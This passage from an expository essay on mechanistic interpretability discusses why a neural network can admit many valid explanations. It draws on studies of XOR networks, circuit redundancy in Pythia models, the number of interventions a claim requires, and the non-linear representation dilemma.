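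The investigator can also change an activation and observe the effect on the network's answers. Because the later layers have fixed weights, only changes along some directions affect those answers. Rotating the activations without adjusting the weights would usually change the answers too. These experiments provide evidence that the distribution of the activations does not.

So the theorem does not directly apply, but the investigator still has to decide what counts as topic in order to write sentences that differ only in topic, which amounts to supplying labels. A sparse autoencoder that learns from activations alone is closer to the learner in the theorem. It assumes that only a few features are active at a time, and its results are reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

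The theorem also assumes that true factors exist. A network may have no single variable for dependence, like the toy network that learned it once for biology and once for business. Better access to such a network would reveal two separate mechanisms, but no shared one.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even with complete access to a network, several explanations of how it works can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is the function that gives *t* from *s* and *b*. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

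The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. They then searched for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of units that might carry its intermediate steps. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches that passed every test. Both algorithms had such matches, so the interventions did not show which one the network used.

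The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five units, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest interpretation still did not narrow them to one.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to language models. Apart from noise, the XOR task has only four different inputs, so there are few cases to test an explanation against. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A model that performs far more tasks may therefore have fewer valid explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

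### Different circuits in the same language model

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for rival circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models read five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and had to supply the target. The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four.

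To find a circuit, the researchers removed connections one by one, keeping those whose removal changed the output by more than a threshold. They removed a connection by replacing its signal with one from a prompt that had random words in place of the repeated five. They ran the search three times for each combination of model and kind of words, which gave 75 circuits.

Even repeated searches with the same kind of words found different connections. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet accuracy hardly changed in any of the five models when the researchers tested a circuit on the words from another search. Circuits from different frequency bands differed slightly more, which could suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

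Further tests count against that interpretation. The researchers started with the connections common to all five kinds of words and added those found with only one kind. The additions improved accuracy on the other kinds 81% to 97% as much as on that kind. In the four larger models, connections found with at least three of the five kinds recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The searches seem to have found different samples of the same set of redundant connections.

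The method might have been unable to detect separate mechanisms. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. They first confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules. In those six, the method detected differences both in the circuits' connections and in what the circuits did.

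This is good evidence that two different circuits can implement the same mechanism. But the experiment varied how common the words were, not their subject matter, and copying a word requires no information about its meaning. A comparable study of dependence would extract one circuit from sentences about parasites and another from sentences about companies, then test each circuit on the other set of sentences.

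### What a limited number of interventions can establish

Some claims about a mechanism are easier to settle than others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out what a finite number of experiments can establish. They ask how much evidence each experiment gives, on average, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If this amount, *D*, is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. If it is positive, a test that is certain to confirm the claim eventually, and has an error rate of at most α, needs on average at least

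log(1/α) / *D*

experiments. With an error rate of 5% and *D* = 0.01, that is 3.0/0.01, or about 300.

One of their examples compares a network in which four units feed back into each other with one in which signals pass only forwards along a chain. If one sets the input and reads the output after a certain delay, the two give exactly the same results, so *D* is zero for any claim that only one of them satisfies. But recording a single unit inside the network is enough to tell them apart, and after about 17 trials the odds in favour of the right network reach 20 to 1.

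He and colleagues then tested claims about which attention heads carry the answer in seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. One task was to recall a country's capital. A typical claim was that replacing the outputs of some set of at most three heads with those from another prompt switches the model to that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. They registered 223 such claims, along with how many interventions each should need, and confirmed 220 of them.

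One example can confirm that some set of heads is enough, but confirming that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out all of them. Testing each head in a model alone took about a thousand interventions, and testing every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. Where the researchers established both claims, they knew the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling capitals, it was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but three in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, although all three models were almost perfectly accurate.

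These results don't rule out the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found, because many different sets can each be enough. The results also depend on the choice of prompts. A claim confirmed on sentences about biology and business covers new sentences of the same kind, but not sentences about software.

### When any algorithm fits

The tests so far matched algorithms to units or heads. But a network may spread a variable over many units, so researchers often look for a map that translates activations into a more convenient form. They change one part of the translated activation, translate it back, and let the network continue. This test is almost meaningless if the map can be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network then matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under fairly weak assumptions such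 as different inputs always producing different activations.

A toy network with two units shows why. Suppose that it produces these activations and that its later layers correctly answer "forward" or "reverse":

| Sentence | Activation | Translation (*s*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| forward, biology | (7, 0) | (1, 1) |
| reverse, biology | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| forward, business | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| reverse, business | (9, 0) | (0, 0) |

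The test for *s* replaces the first number of the forward business sentence, (1, 0), with that of a reverse sentence. The result, (0, 0), translates back to (9, 0), and the network correctly outputs "reverse". Every other swap also gives the correct answer. But the map is only a lookup table, and a lookup table would work just as well for any other four distinct activations. Another table would translate the same activations into *t* and *b*, and would equally support an algorithm that computes *t* first and works out *s* from it.

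Sutter and colleagues found flexible maps that made language models with random weights match an algorithm for a simple grammatical task with 100% accuracy. Each sentence named two people and broke off just as one of them was giving something to the other, and the task was to supply the recipient's name. The models had not been trained, so the match must have come from the maps.

If the map must be linear, the test can fail. The four activations in the table lie on a straight line, and a linear map can't move them to the corners of a square. If the activations were already the corners of a square, with one side for direction and the other for topic, a linear map could recover *s* and *b* but not *t*. A successful match would therefore be evidence about the network.

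However, a linear map misses any variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that such variables exist, and they see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be. But they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may be more informative than whether a match exists.

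Linearity also restricts a decoder less than it seems to when there are only a few kinds of input, which is why Bernardi and colleagues' linear decoder could read out even meaningless groupings of eight digits.

### Which disagreements matter

Having several explanations is harmless if they predict the same results for every input and intervention. One example is the choice of coordinates for the role vectors in Zhang and McCoy's encoder. Méloux and colleagues mention two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They suggest that someone who only needs to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

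It is harmful if the explanations agree on everything tested so far but disagree about a new domain. Consider two accounts of how a network decides whether to answer "forward":

- it answers "forward" when *s* is 1
- it answers "forward" when *s* and *b* are equal

In biology *b* is always 1, so the accounts agree about every sentence and about every intervention that moves an activation from one biology sentence to another. In business *b* is 0, and their answers are always opposite. Testing even one business sentence would therefore help to decide between the accounts, whereas testing more biology sentences would not.

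Bayat Makou and colleagues found a milder case in the largest Pythia model. Circuits extracted with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits extracted with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The full model was at least 92.9% accurate on both. Someone who studied only common words would therefore have found a circuit that explained those words well but rarer ones badly. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more connections. On a second task, which tested grammar, the circuits extracted with more common words transferred better in four of the five models.

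Adding a domain to the tests eliminates the rival splits that give different results there, but others always remain. For any list of domains, there is a rule that reads dependence correctly in all of them and backwards in the next. Most such rules are absurd, but the data don't exclude them. We reject them because they are complicated, which assumes something about how networks work. By Locatello and colleagues' theorem, anyone who learns from data alone must make an assumption of this kind.
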